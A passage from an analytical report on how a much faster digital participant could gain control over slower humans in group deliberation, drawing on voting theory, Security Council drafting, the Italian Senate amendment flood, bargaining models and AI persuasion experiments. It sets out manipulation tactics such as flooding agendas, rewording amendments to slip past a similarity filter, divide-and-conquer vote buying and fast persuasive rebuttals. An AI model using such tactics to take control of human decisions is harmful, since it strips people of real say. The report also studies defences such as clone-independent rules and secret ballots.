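A fast setter could exploit this better than a slow one. A slow setter might need a week to work out and write each proposal, and might run out of time after one or two. A fast one would need seconds, so the number of rounds would depend only on how quickly the members could vote. The setter's power still comes from the sole right to make proposals. If others could propose too, voters 2 and 3 would answer the third proposal by splitting the 100 coins between themselves. Ali and colleagues also report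 that an open-ended process, in which members can always reconsider, severely limits the setter. Their setter does best with a moderate number of rounds and a firm end date, and has reason to invent a deadline where none exists. A long reflection with no fixed end would be safer for slow participants in this respect.

A setter also needs many votes to move a result far from the middle. *Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, uses the "yolk", the smallest circle that meets every line dividing the voters evenly. When members prefer proposals closer to their own ideal, one proposal can beat another only if it lies less than two yolk radii further from the circle's centre. Votes can therefore move a result toward the middle easily, but away from it only in small steps. With a yolk of radius 1, moving the result 40 points outward takes more than 20 votes. A fast setter could plan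 those votes in moments, but slow members would have to take part in each one and would have many chances to notice where the results were heading.

### Near-copies and the voting rule

Many groups rank all the proposals at once instead of voting on them in pairs. If anyone may submit any number of proposals, a fast participant can add a thousand versions of its own proposal. How much these affect the result depends on how the group counts the rankings.

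The Borda count gives each proposal one point for every proposal ranked below it on each ballot. Suppose three voters rank A over B and two rank B over A, so A wins by 3 to 2. Somebody then adds B′, a slightly worse copy of B, which all five rank just below B. The first three voters now each give A two points and B one, and the other two each give B two points and B′ one. A gets six points in total, B seven and B′ two, so B wins even though no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

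More copies let a smaller minority win. If a share p of the voters prefer B and there are k copies, A averages (1 − p)(k + 1) points per ballot and B averages k + p, so B wins when

k > 1/p − 2

A minority of 10 per cent needs nine copies, and a minority of 1 per cent needs 99. These numbers are correct only if A's supporters rank B above all its copies. If A's supporters ranked B and the copies in random order, B would need the support of more than a third of the voters, however many copies it had.

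A's supporters could also add copies of their own proposal. In the example with five voters, B would lose despite its 1,000 copies if there were also 667 copies of A that everybody ranked just below A. Given equal time, A's supporters would write those copies and win, so B's victory would count as control under the equal-time comparison. That victory requires very little speed, though, because anyone with a word processor can make near-copies, and a slow participant who understood the rule could easily produce 667.

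Under plurality voting, where each member names one favourite, copies have the opposite effect. If five of nine members support B and four support A, B wins. If a copy, B′, then takes two of B's five votes, A wins with four votes to B's three and B′'s two. A fast participant would therefore harm its own cause by submitting many versions of its own proposal. It could instead divide its opponents by writing variants of their proposal, and because it would have read everything they wrote, it would know which variants might appeal to them.

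Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, named the property that blocks both tricks. Clones are options that every voter ranks together, with no other option between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing some of them doesn't change the group's overall chance of winning or any other option's chance. Plurality voting and the Borda count fail this test.

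Tideman proposed ranked pairs, a rule that almost always passes. It compares the options two at a time and accepts the results from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. In the example, B beats B′ by 5 to 0, and A beats each of them by 3 to 2. A wins, and would still win against 1,000 copies of B. In *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, Zavist and Tideman (1989) added a way of breaking ties that makes the rule always pass.

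A group can therefore make itself immune to near-copies by choosing the right rule, and the slow participants lose nothing by it. The rule does not protect against proposals that differ in substance, which voters will rank in different places. *Borda count in n dimensional issue space*, by Feld and Grofman, examines how the Borda winner changes with the options listed. The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that other ranking rules have some version of the same weakness, unless they ignore unanimous preferences or let one voter decide everything. Finding a new proposal that changes the result takes much more thought than copying an old one, so a fast participant would have a real advantage here over a slow one with a word processor.

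### Who holds the pen at the Security Council

A few members of the United Nations Security Council have written most of its texts for about two decades. The Council has five permanent members with a veto and ten elected members who serve for two years. The member that drafts resolutions on a subject and leads the negotiations is called its "penholder". Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026) finds that France, the United Kingdom and the United States still hold or share the pen on most subjects, although other members have joined them more often since 2022. These three countries designated themselves as penholders, and any other member may put forward a rival draft, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement will sit on the Security Council in 2022*, from The Procedure of the UN Security Council.

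The penholder usually agrees a draft with the other permanent members before the elected members see it. The Global Observatory's *Sharing the Pen in the UN Security Council* (2023) describes a first "zero" draft that goes to close allies, followed by negotiations too short for elected members to contribute much. Security Council Report's *October 2016 Monthly Forecast* (2016) recounts that elected members sometimes received the text very shortly before the intended vote. One member's request can be enough to delay a vote, if a member is willing to make it, as in 2008, when the Council postponed a vote on Iran by several days because South Africa asked for time for its capital to study the draft.

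The best evidence that drafting brings influence comes from Andrea Knapp's *Speech is silver, resolutions are gold* (2026). Knapp inferred what states wanted from 15,000 speeches about humanitarian emergencies between 1990 and 2019, measured how closely the resolutions resembled the speeches in meaning, and checked the method in 74 interviews with diplomats. States that drafted a resolution were more likely to find their preferences in it, while those that held the Council's rotating presidency gained no systematic benefit. The president chairs the meetings but, unlike the setter in McKelvey's theorem, cannot stop others from proposing.

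These results are correlations, and states may volunteer to draft where they already expect to get their way. The main penholders are also permanent members with vetoes. Gifkins (2021), in *Beyond the Veto*, argues that permanent members dominate the negotiations in ways that go well beyond the veto, which makes it hard to say how much of their influence comes from drafting alone.

In February 2025 the United States drafted a resolution on the war in Ukraine by itself. The text called for a swift end to the conflict but did not reaffirm Ukraine's territorial integrity or mention Russia's full-scale invasion. It passed with ten votes, while the five European members abstained. They would have preferred a different text but had to choose between this one and none, much as in the setter model.

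Russia, on the other hand, has often put rival drafts to a vote, sometimes without negotiating them, and most have failed for lack of support. Writing more drafts does not win a member more votes for them. A veto can also block a draft that has wide support. The ten elected members jointly wrote three drafts on Gaza in 2024 and 2025 that each won 14 of the 15 votes, and the United States vetoed all three.

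Rival drafts can also lead to a compromise. When China and Pakistan circulated a resolution on Afghanistan in 2025, South Korea and the United States circulated another the next day, and the members had the two merged. South Korea and the United States could respond within a day because diplomats on both sides write at the same speed. A slow participant would struggle to write a detailed alternative to a text that a fast mind had spent years of subjective time on.

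The three states justify their role as penholders mainly by their institutional memory and capacity. Some smaller African missions prefer to advise a penholder quietly, partly because they lack the staff to draft. No rule requires it, but drafting has tended to go to members who can do a lot of it, and a fast participant could do more than anyone else. In a deliberation with both fast and slow members, the slow ones might well let a fast one do the drafting simply because it was convenient.

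### Eighty-two million amendments

In September 2015 the Italian Senate was debating a constitutional reform, proposed by Matteo Renzi's government, that would have replaced the Senate with a much weaker chamber of regional representatives. On 23 September Roberto Calderoli, a vice-president of the Senate and a leader of the opposition Northern League, filed 82,730,460 amendments. "I am pretty sure I've beaten all the records," he said, according to The Local's *82 million amendments stall Renzi's reform*. A computer program had generated the amendments by changing a letter or a full stop in the same sentences. Calderoli handed in 200 on paper and the rest on DVD, the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano reported. The rules required the Senate to print each one on a separate sheet, which by one estimate would have used 412 tonnes of paper.

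Software of this kind starts from a template in which some words have alternatives. Notarstefano (2016), in *Automated Clustering of Similar Amendments*, a talk at the physics laboratory CERN, traces it to programs that marketers use to mislead search engines by generating many versions of one web page. Two places with two wordings each give four versions, and 27 such places give 134 million. Notarstefano compares the result to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by sending it more requests than it can handle.

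At one minute per amendment, the Senate would have needed 157 years without a break. In negotiations, the League withdrew more than ten million amendments, and SEL, a small left-wing party, withdrew some 62,000 and kept about 1,100 that dealt with the substance. More than 70 million remained.

On 29 September the Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, ruled them inadmissible all at once. Adnkronos' *Italy's Senate speaker says over 70 million amendments to key reform bill 'inadmissible'* (2015) reports him saying that he could not examine such an "abnormal number" and keep to the parliamentary calendar, and that accepting them would set a precedent for blocking Parliament indefinitely. His ruling was final. It left about 383,500 amendments from all parties, which would still have taken 266 days at a minute each, and the final vote was two weeks away.

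The next day, senators fought over a much shorter text. The Senate votes first on the amendments that would change a bill most, and when one passes, it drops any later ones that conflict with it. Roberto Cociancich, a senator from Renzi's party, had proposed an amendment that rewrote the bill's first article. Passing it would eliminate every later amendment to that article, along with 19 secret votes that the government feared losing. Italians call this a "kangaroo" because it lets the chamber jump over other amendments. Calderoli called it an attack on democracy. Grasso threw out a similar amendment by another senator from the same party, but not this one.

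The Senate approved the bill on 13 October, the date already fixed for the vote (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico*, 2015), so the 82 million amendments did not delay its decision. Italian voters rejected the reform in a referendum in December 2016, which was the outcome Calderoli wanted.

The flood of amendments shifted power to the person who filtered them. Ordinarily a presiding officer decides whether each amendment is admissible, and members can argue about each decision. Once there were too many to read, Grasso had to reject them in bulk, and any serious objection among the 70 million would have been rejected too. He used that power against obstruction by a program that changed full stops, and few people would say he was wrong to. A less scrupulous president could use the same excuse to discard amendments he disliked.

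A fast participant would therefore gain little from flooding a group with proposals if the slow members appoint whoever filters them, and it might lose its serious proposals along with the rest. This changes if the group looks for someone who can read 70 million texts and appoints a fast participant. The participant that submitted them, or an equally fast ally, would then decide which proposals the others could vote on.

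Calderoli did all this without a fast mind. A participant at s = 1,000 who wrote one amendment per minute of its own time, without rest, would have taken 57 days to write as many. But it could have made each one different in substance, so nobody could have dismissed them as variations on a few sentences.

### Sorting amendments by machine

The Senate has since built a tool called Similis to help its staff handle large numbers of amendments. *Clustering Similar Amendments at the Italian Senate* (Agnoloni, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Similis counts the word stems in each amendment and compares the counts, scoring the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. It then groups amendments so that every pair in a group scores at least 0.8, and the Senate can vote on each group together. The IPU, the international organisation of parliaments, reports that grouping is almost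 instant and that staff review every result before anyone acts on it.

The developers compared the tool's groups of amendments with those Senate staff had made by hand for two bills. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, the tool scored 0.95 for one bill and 0.71 for the other. Many of the mistakes came from amendments with nearly the same wording but different effects, such as "delete number 1" and "delete number 2". When the developers converted each legal reference into a single distinctive word before comparing the texts, the lower score rose to 0.87.

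The opposite mistake is failing to match two amendments that have the same effect in different words. *Clustering Amendments with Semantic Embeddings* (Sajeva, Iannucci and colleagues, 2024) presents CLAMSE, a prototype meant to avoid this mistake by using language models to compare meanings. On the harder bill it scored 0.73, slightly above the basic version of Similis but well below the version that handles legal references. CLAMSE also ignores which article an amendment concerns, so it can group identical sentences that would change different parts of the law.

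Similis suits a few thousand amendments. It has to compare about 780,000 pairs for 1,247 amendments, but 82.7 million amendments would make 3.4 million billion pairs, which would take over a century to compare at a million per second. A simpler program could recognise texts made from one template much faster. A fast participant who knew the threshold could defeat either program by rewording each amendment until it scored 0.79 against all the others. If the amendments also differed in substance, no program could properly merge them, and the group would have to choose which ones to consider.

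One way to choose among proposals is to limit the number per member, and another is to make them harder to submit. *Busy Voters* (Lupia 1992), a study of referendums, includes expensive access to the ballot among the conditions that help voters with little time keep an agenda-setter in check. If making a proposal is expensive, voters can infer that the proposer wants a change large enough to justify the expense. To restrain a fast participant, the requirement has to be difficult even for that participant. Requiring a 50-page justification for every amendment would hardly slow it down and would burden everyone else. Requiring the signatures of 20 slow members would limit it to amendments that 20 people were willing to read and support.

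## Building and rebuilding coalitions

A proposal needs supporters as well as an author. A fast participant's advantage in finding them depends on whether they are also fast.

### Talks at two speeds

Conversations with slow members go at their pace. If a slow member needs an hour to hear a plan and a night to think about it, a fast organiser gets the answer the next morning, as a slow organiser would. But the fast organiser can hold many of these conversations at once. A slow organiser who wants half an hour with each of 99 other members needs about six working days. A fast one could correspond with all 99 in a single half hour, and would have five subjective hours for each of them.

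Each slow member can still follow only one conversation at a time. If 20 fast participants each wanted half an hour a day with the same slow member, they would need ten hours of that member's day. They would have to compete for that time, and the slow member could choose whom to hear.

Fast members can negotiate with one another at full speed. If 20 of them negotiate for 100 rounds and spend a subjective day on each, they finish in 2.4 hours of wall-clock time, while slow members following the same routine would need 100 days. In a session that opens at 9:00 a.m., the fast members could agree on a common text and a division of the gains before 11:30. They could then approach slow members who have not yet begun to talk to one another.

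Fast coalitions can also fall apart quickly. When members divide a fixed prize by majority vote, somebody outside the winning coalition can always offer one of its members more, as in the division of the 100 coins. Fast participants could go through hundreds of these defections in a day, and a slow ally who joined in the morning might find by the afternoon that the coalition had different members and aims. Fast participants can also rebuild a coalition quickly, unless they need a slow member's vote to replace the one they lost.

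Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations than among humans, partly because leaders could run faster than the people they lead. He also expects faster emulations to coordinate with each other more easily in contests with slower ones. He argues that the more important a negotiation is, the more a participant gains from running faster and out-thinking the other side.

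Two of Hanson's reasons for expecting strong rulers depend on copying, which speed alone does not make possible. A ruler could fill sensitive posts with short-lived copies, and could reassure wary citizens with a "safe", a sealed computer in which a copy of the ruler reveals its secrets to a copy of the citizen and which outputs only a yes or no. Speed lets a leader supervise more people, but that better explains how a ruler would keep control of an organisation than how it would win office where each member has a vote. Hanson's point about coordination is more relevant here, because a group of fast members can act as a bloc before anyone else has organised.

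### What a united bloc can decide

Suppose 100 members vote on a proposal that needs 51 votes. Twenty fast members always vote together, and each of the other 80 in effect tosses a coin. On average, 40 of the 80 vote yes. If the bloc votes yes, the proposal needs only 31 of the 80 and passes about 98 per cent of the time. If the bloc votes no, the proposal needs 51 of the 80 and passes about one per cent of the time. The bloc therefore decides the outcome about 97 per cent of the time, although it has a fifth of the members.

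The fast members' power comes from voting together, since a single member in the same group decides only about eight per cent of votes. Speed matters because it lets them unite first. If 20 other members formed an opposing bloc, the two blocs would cancel out, and the fast members' proposals would pass only about 45 per cent of the time. Slow members could form such a bloc given enough time to negotiate, so the fast bloc's advantage over them counts as control under the equal-time comparison.

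Coin tosses poorly describe members who care about the question, since those who have read the same documents or share the same interests tend to vote alike. To allow for this, suppose that the other 80 members all have the same probability of voting yes, which is set anew before each vote and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The number of yes votes among them is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80. The bloc decides the result only when that number is from 31 to 50, which is 20 of the 81 possibilities.

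| Size of the bloc, out of 100 | Votes it decides if the others toss coins | Votes it decides if the others share a leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1% |
| 5 | 39% | 5% |
| 10 | 71% | 11% |
| 20 | 97% | 25% |

The bloc has less power if slow members lean against its proposal. If each of the 80 slow members has a 60 per cent chance of opposing it, the proposal still passes about 63 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent, it passes about six per cent of the time. A fast bloc could therefore settle many questions on which slow members have no strong view, but it would usually lose when a large majority of them object, even if they had not organised.

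The bloc's members also hold its power jointly, so they have to agree on a position. A fast participant who wants something unusual may have to give up most of that aim to join. If the bloc settles its position by internal majority, 11 of its 20 members can direct all 20 votes, and the other nine get little from belonging. Those nine may do better in an alliance with slow participants.

### When a strong member makes a costly partner

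In 1989 David Baron and John Ferejohn published a model of bargaining in legislatures that shows whom a member would choose as a partner. Members have to divide a fixed prize. In each round, a random draw picks one member to propose a division, and the others accept or reject it as it stands. If a majority accepts, the game ends, and otherwise there is another draw. A member's recognition probability is the chance that the draw picks them. The right to propose can pass to another member after each failure, unlike in the setter model, where only one member can ever propose.

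Theorists usually look for a stationary equilibrium, in which members behave the same way in every round whatever happened before. A member then votes yes if the offer is at least as good as what they could expect after a rejection. The proposer offers just enough to win a majority, choosing the members who will accept the least, and gives everyone else nothing. If there are three members, each equally likely to be chosen as proposer, and none loses anything by waiting, each can expect a third of the prize after a rejection, so the proposer offers one partner a third and keeps two-thirds.

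Now let one of the three be a fast participant with recognition probability p, while the two slow members share the remaining probability equally. Write v for the fast member's expected share and w for each slow member's, so v + 2w = 1. Suppose v is larger than w. The fast member is then the more expensive partner, because it will accept nothing less than v. Each slow member prefers to make a deal with the other, and the fast member gets something only when it proposes. It then pays one slow member w and keeps the rest, so

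v = p(1 − w)

Since w = (1 − v)/2, this becomes v = p(1 + v)/2, which gives

v = p/(2 − p)

The fast member's expected share is more than a third only if p, the probability that it proposes, is more than a half. For any p from a third to a half, all the members have equal expected shares, because if the fast member's share rose above a third, the slow members would stop choosing it as a partner and its share would fall again. At p = 0.4, for example, it proposes 40 per cent of the time and keeps two-thirds of the prize, and it joins another member's coalition 20 per cent of the time and receives a third, so its average share is a third.

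| Fast member's recognition probability (p) | How often it joins as somebody else's partner | Its expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | never | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | never | 0.43 |
| 0.75 | never | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | never | 0.82 |
| 1 | never | 1.00 |

In this model, a moderate advantage in making proposals is therefore worth nothing, while a large one is worth nearly everything. The slow members don't need to conspire to cancel out a moderate advantage, because each of them picks the partner who will accept less.

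The result agrees with more general theorems. In *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model*, Eraslan (2002) proved that all stationary equilibria give the same expected shares. When members are equally patient, a member's share never falls as its recognition probability rises, which is consistent with a share that stays level and then climbs. In *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, Evdokimov (2026) extends uniqueness for three members under majority rule to cases where some coalitions have more to divide than others, provided that every equilibrium reaches agreement immediately.

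Kalandrakis (2004), in *Proposal Rights and Political Power*, gives equations for checking the expected shares. Each member's share must equal the average of what they would get under each proposal, weighted by how likely that proposal is. At p = 0.9, a slow member expects 0.09, which is the rounded sum of 0.041 from the fast member's offers, 0.045 from the slow member's own proposals and 0.005 from the other slow member's proposals.

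Kalandrakis also proved that, under any voting rule where adding supporters never turns a win into a loss, any expected division of the prize can be produced by adjusting how likely each member is to propose. In one example with three members, a dictator's vote alone decides the outcome, but the dictator proposes only once in 36 rounds on average and expects a ninth of the prize, while the other two expect four-ninths each. The example requires a dictator who loses something by waiting, since a perfectly patient one could refuse every offer until it was their turn to propose. Equal votes still do not guarantee equal power if speed affects who gets to propose.

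The formula p/(2 − p) also holds for any larger odd number of patient members who decide by simple majority, but the point at which a fast member starts to gain changes with the size of the group. In a group of 101, it gains once its recognition probability exceeds about two per cent, roughly twice an equal chance. If it makes half of all the proposals, it expects a third of the prize, while the other hundred members expect two-thirds of one per cent each.

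How speed changes p depends on the procedure. If the chair draws a member by lot, all three have the same chance however fast they are. If the chair draws from a pile of submitted texts and each slow member has submitted one, a fast member needs to submit only 18 to reach p = 0.9 and an expected share of 0.82. With equal time, the slow members would submit as many texts, and each member would expect a third of the prize. The fast member's control through speed is therefore 0.82 − 0.33, or 49 per cent of the prize. If the chair gives the floor to whoever asks first, the fast member gets the whole prize.

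### Knowing who comes next

A fast participant may be able to take the whole prize by proposing first just once. *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2019) shows that if a proposal needs q votes and members can always rule out at least q people as the next proposer, the first proposer gets everything, regardless of each member's chance of being chosen to propose. Announcing the next proposer one round ahead is enough to produce this result.

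This happens because a member who will not propose next will accept a small share. Suppose three members, none of them perfectly patient, always know who will propose next, and let λ be the smallest share that any proposer keeps. A member who will not propose next can expect at most 1 − λ from the next round, which is worth slightly less now because of the wait. The current proposer can win that member's vote by offering this slightly smaller amount. If λ were below 1, every proposer could therefore keep more than λ, which contradicts its definition. So λ must be 1, and the proposer's partner accepts nothing because they would get nothing in the next round either.

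In this model, a published list of speakers helps whoever speaks first, although such a list usually protects slow members by giving them time to prepare. Ali and colleagues note that less predictable turns would make results more equal. A group could make turns less predictable by drawing each proposer only after the last vote has failed. Ali and colleagues also devised a procedure in which a proposal reaches a vote only after several designated members have each moved to vote on it. If members are patient and amendments are unlimited, this can produce quite equal divisions even if everybody knows the order of speakers.

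### What people do in experiments

Proposers in laboratory experiments take more than other participants, but far less than these models predict. The first experiment on the Baron–Ferejohn game with no fixed number of rounds used committees of five. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (Agranov, 2020), a survey of the field, reports that proposers took a much smaller share than predicted, even after playing many times. An open rule reduced their share further.

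Complexity seems to be part of the reason. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025), groups of three students divided a prize over at most one, two or three rounds. In one version of the longest game, everyone knows that Alice proposes first, Bob second and Carol third. Each receives a fallback payment if all three proposals fail. Theory predicts that Alice will nearly always take everything. Carol would be powerful in the last round, so Bob would leave her out in the second. Since she would get nothing from Bob, she should accept an offer of nothing from Alice in the first.

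Few people reasoned this way. At Caltech, proposers who made a deal with only the weaker partner kept an average of 77 per cent of the prize in one-round games, 69 per cent in two-round games and just over half in three-round games. Across the whole experiment, first proposers in three-round games averaged less than half the prize, and knowing the order of proposers in advance made no difference to their share. Fairness had no visible effect on votes in the simplest games, but voters became more likely to reject unequal offers in the three-round games.

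This limits how much extra thinking time helps a proposer. A fast participant could work out in seconds that Carol's position is weak, but if Carol doesn't see it, she will vote down an offer that exploits it. Agranov and colleagues found that, given how people actually voted, the most profitable proposals in complex games were close to an equal split between the partners, so failing to follow the strategy protected the slow members.

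Talking can weaken this protection. In experiments with five-member committees that decided by majority, players who could message each other privately before the proposal competed for a place in the coalition by telling the proposer how little they would accept. The proposer chose those who asked for the least. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that this raised proposers' shares significantly. A fast participant could solicit such competing offers from every slow member at once. When agreement had to be unanimous, players mostly wrote public messages about fairness, and the results became more equal.

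People also hold grudges. Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, pooled the data from all majority-rule experiments on the model through 2018 and found that players retaliated against members whose proposals had failed and against those who had supported those proposals. Fear of retaliation may deter proposers from asking for too much. A fast participant in a long deliberation would need the same people's votes repeatedly, so it would have good reason to worry about its reputation.

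### A partner worth having

The Baron–Ferejohn model has a fixed prize, so whatever one member gains, others lose. In many real negotiations, some coalitions achieve more than others, and a fast member might be worth including for the work it can do. Evdokimov finds that if a member adds the same extra amount to every coalition it joins, its expected payoff rises by at most that amount. This result holds for a broad class of cases in which members always agree without delay.

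In a trading experiment, one player's use of AI also benefited the others. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play games in groups of three, exchanging coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one version, players could hand over their turns to an AI delegate. The delegate proposed better trades than people did, and this raised the trading gains of players who were not using it by 21.6 per cent. The experiment compared the quality of proposals and did not test speed, but it gives some reason to expect that a fast participant would help its partners when there are unexploited gains, even if it would take from them when dividing a fixed amount.

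Speed also lets a fast participant win allies by doing work for them. It can do a full day's research for a slow member in 29 seconds. In just over three hours, it could do a week's work for each of 80 slow members and ask for their votes in return, an offer no slow participant of equal wealth could match.

### Winning votes one at a time

An organiser can sometimes get people to support something that harms all of them by making each a separate offer. Economists call these divide-and-conquer offers. In 1991, Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley described how a firm could use them to keep out a rival by signing customers to exclusive contracts.

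Suppose a fast participant would gain 20 from a charter and each of three slow members would lose 10. The charter passes if two of the three support it, so the fast participant offers each of them 1 to sign a pledge of support, payable if it passes. A member who expects the other two to sign will sign as well, because the charter will pass anyway and signing brings the payment. All three sign, and each loses 9. If they had agreed to refuse, the charter would have failed, and none of them could have gained by breaking the agreement alone. A short conversation might therefore have prevented the loss, so the fast participant would want their signatures before they could talk.

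Other offers work even when the members have talked to each other. Suppose the fast participant immediately pays the first member 11, more than that member's loss, for a binding pledge. It then offers the second member 1. If the second refuses, the fast participant can pay the third 11 and still gain, because the remaining vote is worth 20 to it. The second member can foresee this and accepts the 1. The fast participant has spent 12 to get 20. The slow members together have lost 30 and received 12.

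The second and third members could foresee this and promise each other to refuse, but the third would do better to break the promise and take the 11, so they would need a pact with a penalty for breaking it. *Contracts and externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2006) studies a related problem in which each person who signs makes refusing less attractive for the rest, and it rules out failures of coordination. An earlier version of the paper (2003) describes good offers to several people at once, followed by much worse offers to the others one by one. When the organiser can return to the same person repeatedly, people can sometimes delay the outcome, but they eventually give in.

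Votes allow an even cheaper method. Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, shows that an outsider can manipulate a committee at no cost if it can reward decisive votes differently from others. Take the same charter and suppose the fast participant promises each slow member 11 for a yes vote that turns out to be decisive, and 1 for any other yes vote. Each member then faces these results:

| How the other two vote | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
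|---|---|---|
| Both yes | −10 | −10 + 1 = −9 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | −10 + 11 = +1 |
| Both no | 0 | +1 |

Voting yes is better by 1 in every row, so each member votes yes whatever they expect the others to do. With three yes votes, nobody's vote is decisive, and the fast participant pays 3 in total. It could offer much less than 1 and still succeed. It only has to convince the members that it could pay 22 if the vote were two to one, since both yes votes would then be decisive.

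People of ordinary speed could carry out any of these schemes. Speed makes them easier to use in large groups, because a fast participant could work out a separate offer for each member and revise all of them after every reply. Speed also makes the defence harder, because slow members might need weeks to negotiate a binding pact that, given equal time, they could have ready before the first offer arrived.

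Voting rules can make such offers more expensive or impossible. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, find that the cheapest strategy is to publicly offer small bribes to a large majority, whose members accept because they expect the proposal to pass anyway. Requiring a larger majority makes a diverse committee more expensive to buy, while open voting makes it cheaper. A secret ballot in which nobody can prove how they voted would also defeat the offers in the table, because the fast participant could not tell whom to pay.

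### Bargaining under an AI label

Fast participants may also have trouble finding partners just because people know they are digital. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people in the United States bargain online in groups of three. Each group divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could settle the division by keeping to the same agreement for ten seconds. The points lost value over two minutes, so delay left everyone with less to divide.

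The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human, and none of them knew their own label. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less. They took part in 83.5 per cent of final agreements, compared with 88.2 per cent for players labelled human. Being left out of agreements accounted for 29 per cent of the difference in earnings, and getting worse terms when included accounted for the other 71 per cent. When players labelled human faced one opponent with each label, their opening offers gave an average of 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI.

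The penalty was nearly twice as large when two of the three players were labelled human. It showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds. Telling players that the AI was acting for a person made little difference, although the data don't rule out a small effect. A slow member who sent an AI to bargain for them might therefore face the same penalty.

All the players were human, so the experiment measures how people react to the label but not how well a fast mind would bargain. For a mind at s = 1,000, a two-minute round would last 33 subjective hours, long enough to plan for every reply. The penalty also looks small compared with the effect of proposal rights in the Baron–Ferejohn model. If the penalty carried over in full, a fast participant that made 90 per cent of the proposals would expect about two-thirds of the prize instead of 82 per cent, which is still twice an equal share.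 With an equal chance to propose, it would expect less than a third.

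## Answering every objection

Offers and blocs can settle a vote without changing anyone's mind. A long inquiry into values is supposed to proceed by argument, where a fast participant has another advantage because it can answer every objection. Whether it wins depends on how the audience treats unanswered points and on whether someone equally fast is arguing the other side.

### From objection to reply

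Suppose a slow member posts a one-page objection to a fast participant's plan at 10:00 a.m., and the fast participant replies at 10:10. In those ten minutes it has a subjective week to work out what the objection depends on, search for answers and choose the one most likely to persuade the other members. By the time most of them read the objection, the reply will already be below it. The fast participant could also predict the likely objections and answer them in the plan itself. In the experiment with product reviews, the source people saw first anchored their judgement, so answering an objection before anyone raises it may work even better.

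The week's search for an answer helps everyone if the objection rests on a mistake or exposes a fault that the fast participant can repair. If the objection is sound and the fault can't be repaired, no good answer exists, and the fast participant can only use the extra time to find a bad answer that sounds convincing.

Choosing the most persuasive answer seems to help less than one might expect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom chat with AI models that tried to change their minds about political issues. They measured agreement on a 100-point scale. In some conversations the model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at every turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would persuade most. This moved people 2.3 points further for open-source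 models but only about 0.6 points further for commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter much. Giving the models information about the person added only 0.4 points on average. A fast participant with a week to spare could also research and reason, so these figures are a weak guide to how much that week would help.

### Unanswered points and the cost of refutation

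A burden of proof determines who has to make their case, and who loses if nobody does. If the burden lies on whoever makes a claim, others can safely ignore an unsupported claim. Under the opposite convention, an unanswered point counts as won. Competitive debating works somewhat like this. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) note in *AI safety via debate* that judges penalise debaters who leave any of their opponent's arguments unanswered.

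That convention favours whoever makes the most claims, because a claim often takes less work to make than to refute. Anyone can write "the survey left out rural households" in a minute, but checking whether it did might take an hour. At those rates, an eight-hour day goes as follows.

| Who makes claims | Who answers them | Claims made | Claims answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 480 | 8 |
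| Fast | Slow | 480,000 | 8 |
| Slow | Fast | 480 | 480 |
| Fast | Fast | 480,000 | 8,000 |

The fast participant can answer every claim from up to 16 slow opponents at once, while a slow participant can answer only one in 60,000 of the fast one's claims. When both sides run at the same speed, each can answer one claim in 60, so neither gains an advantage. The fast participant's gains from this convention would therefore disappear if both sides had equal time, so they count as control.

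Irving and colleagues propose a different rule for their own form of debate, under which a participant wins by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many others there are. This makes extra claims risky. If a participant makes 1,000 claims and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, about ten will be false, and the opponent needs to find only one of them. But a slow opponent who checked one claim an hour in random order would need to check 91 on average to find a false one, which would take more than 11 working days.

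This rule also needs care when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They also worry that a judge who sees one point exposed as misleading may still believe another that is more emotionally convincing.

### Volume, claims and accuracy

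Making more claims tends to help in persuasion experiments, much as it does under that debating convention. In the 2025 experiments, AI models used various strategies in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Being able to reply seemed to matter too. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41 per cent further than a 200-word message from the same model, although a conversation also has room for more claims.

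Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to use facts and evidence. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

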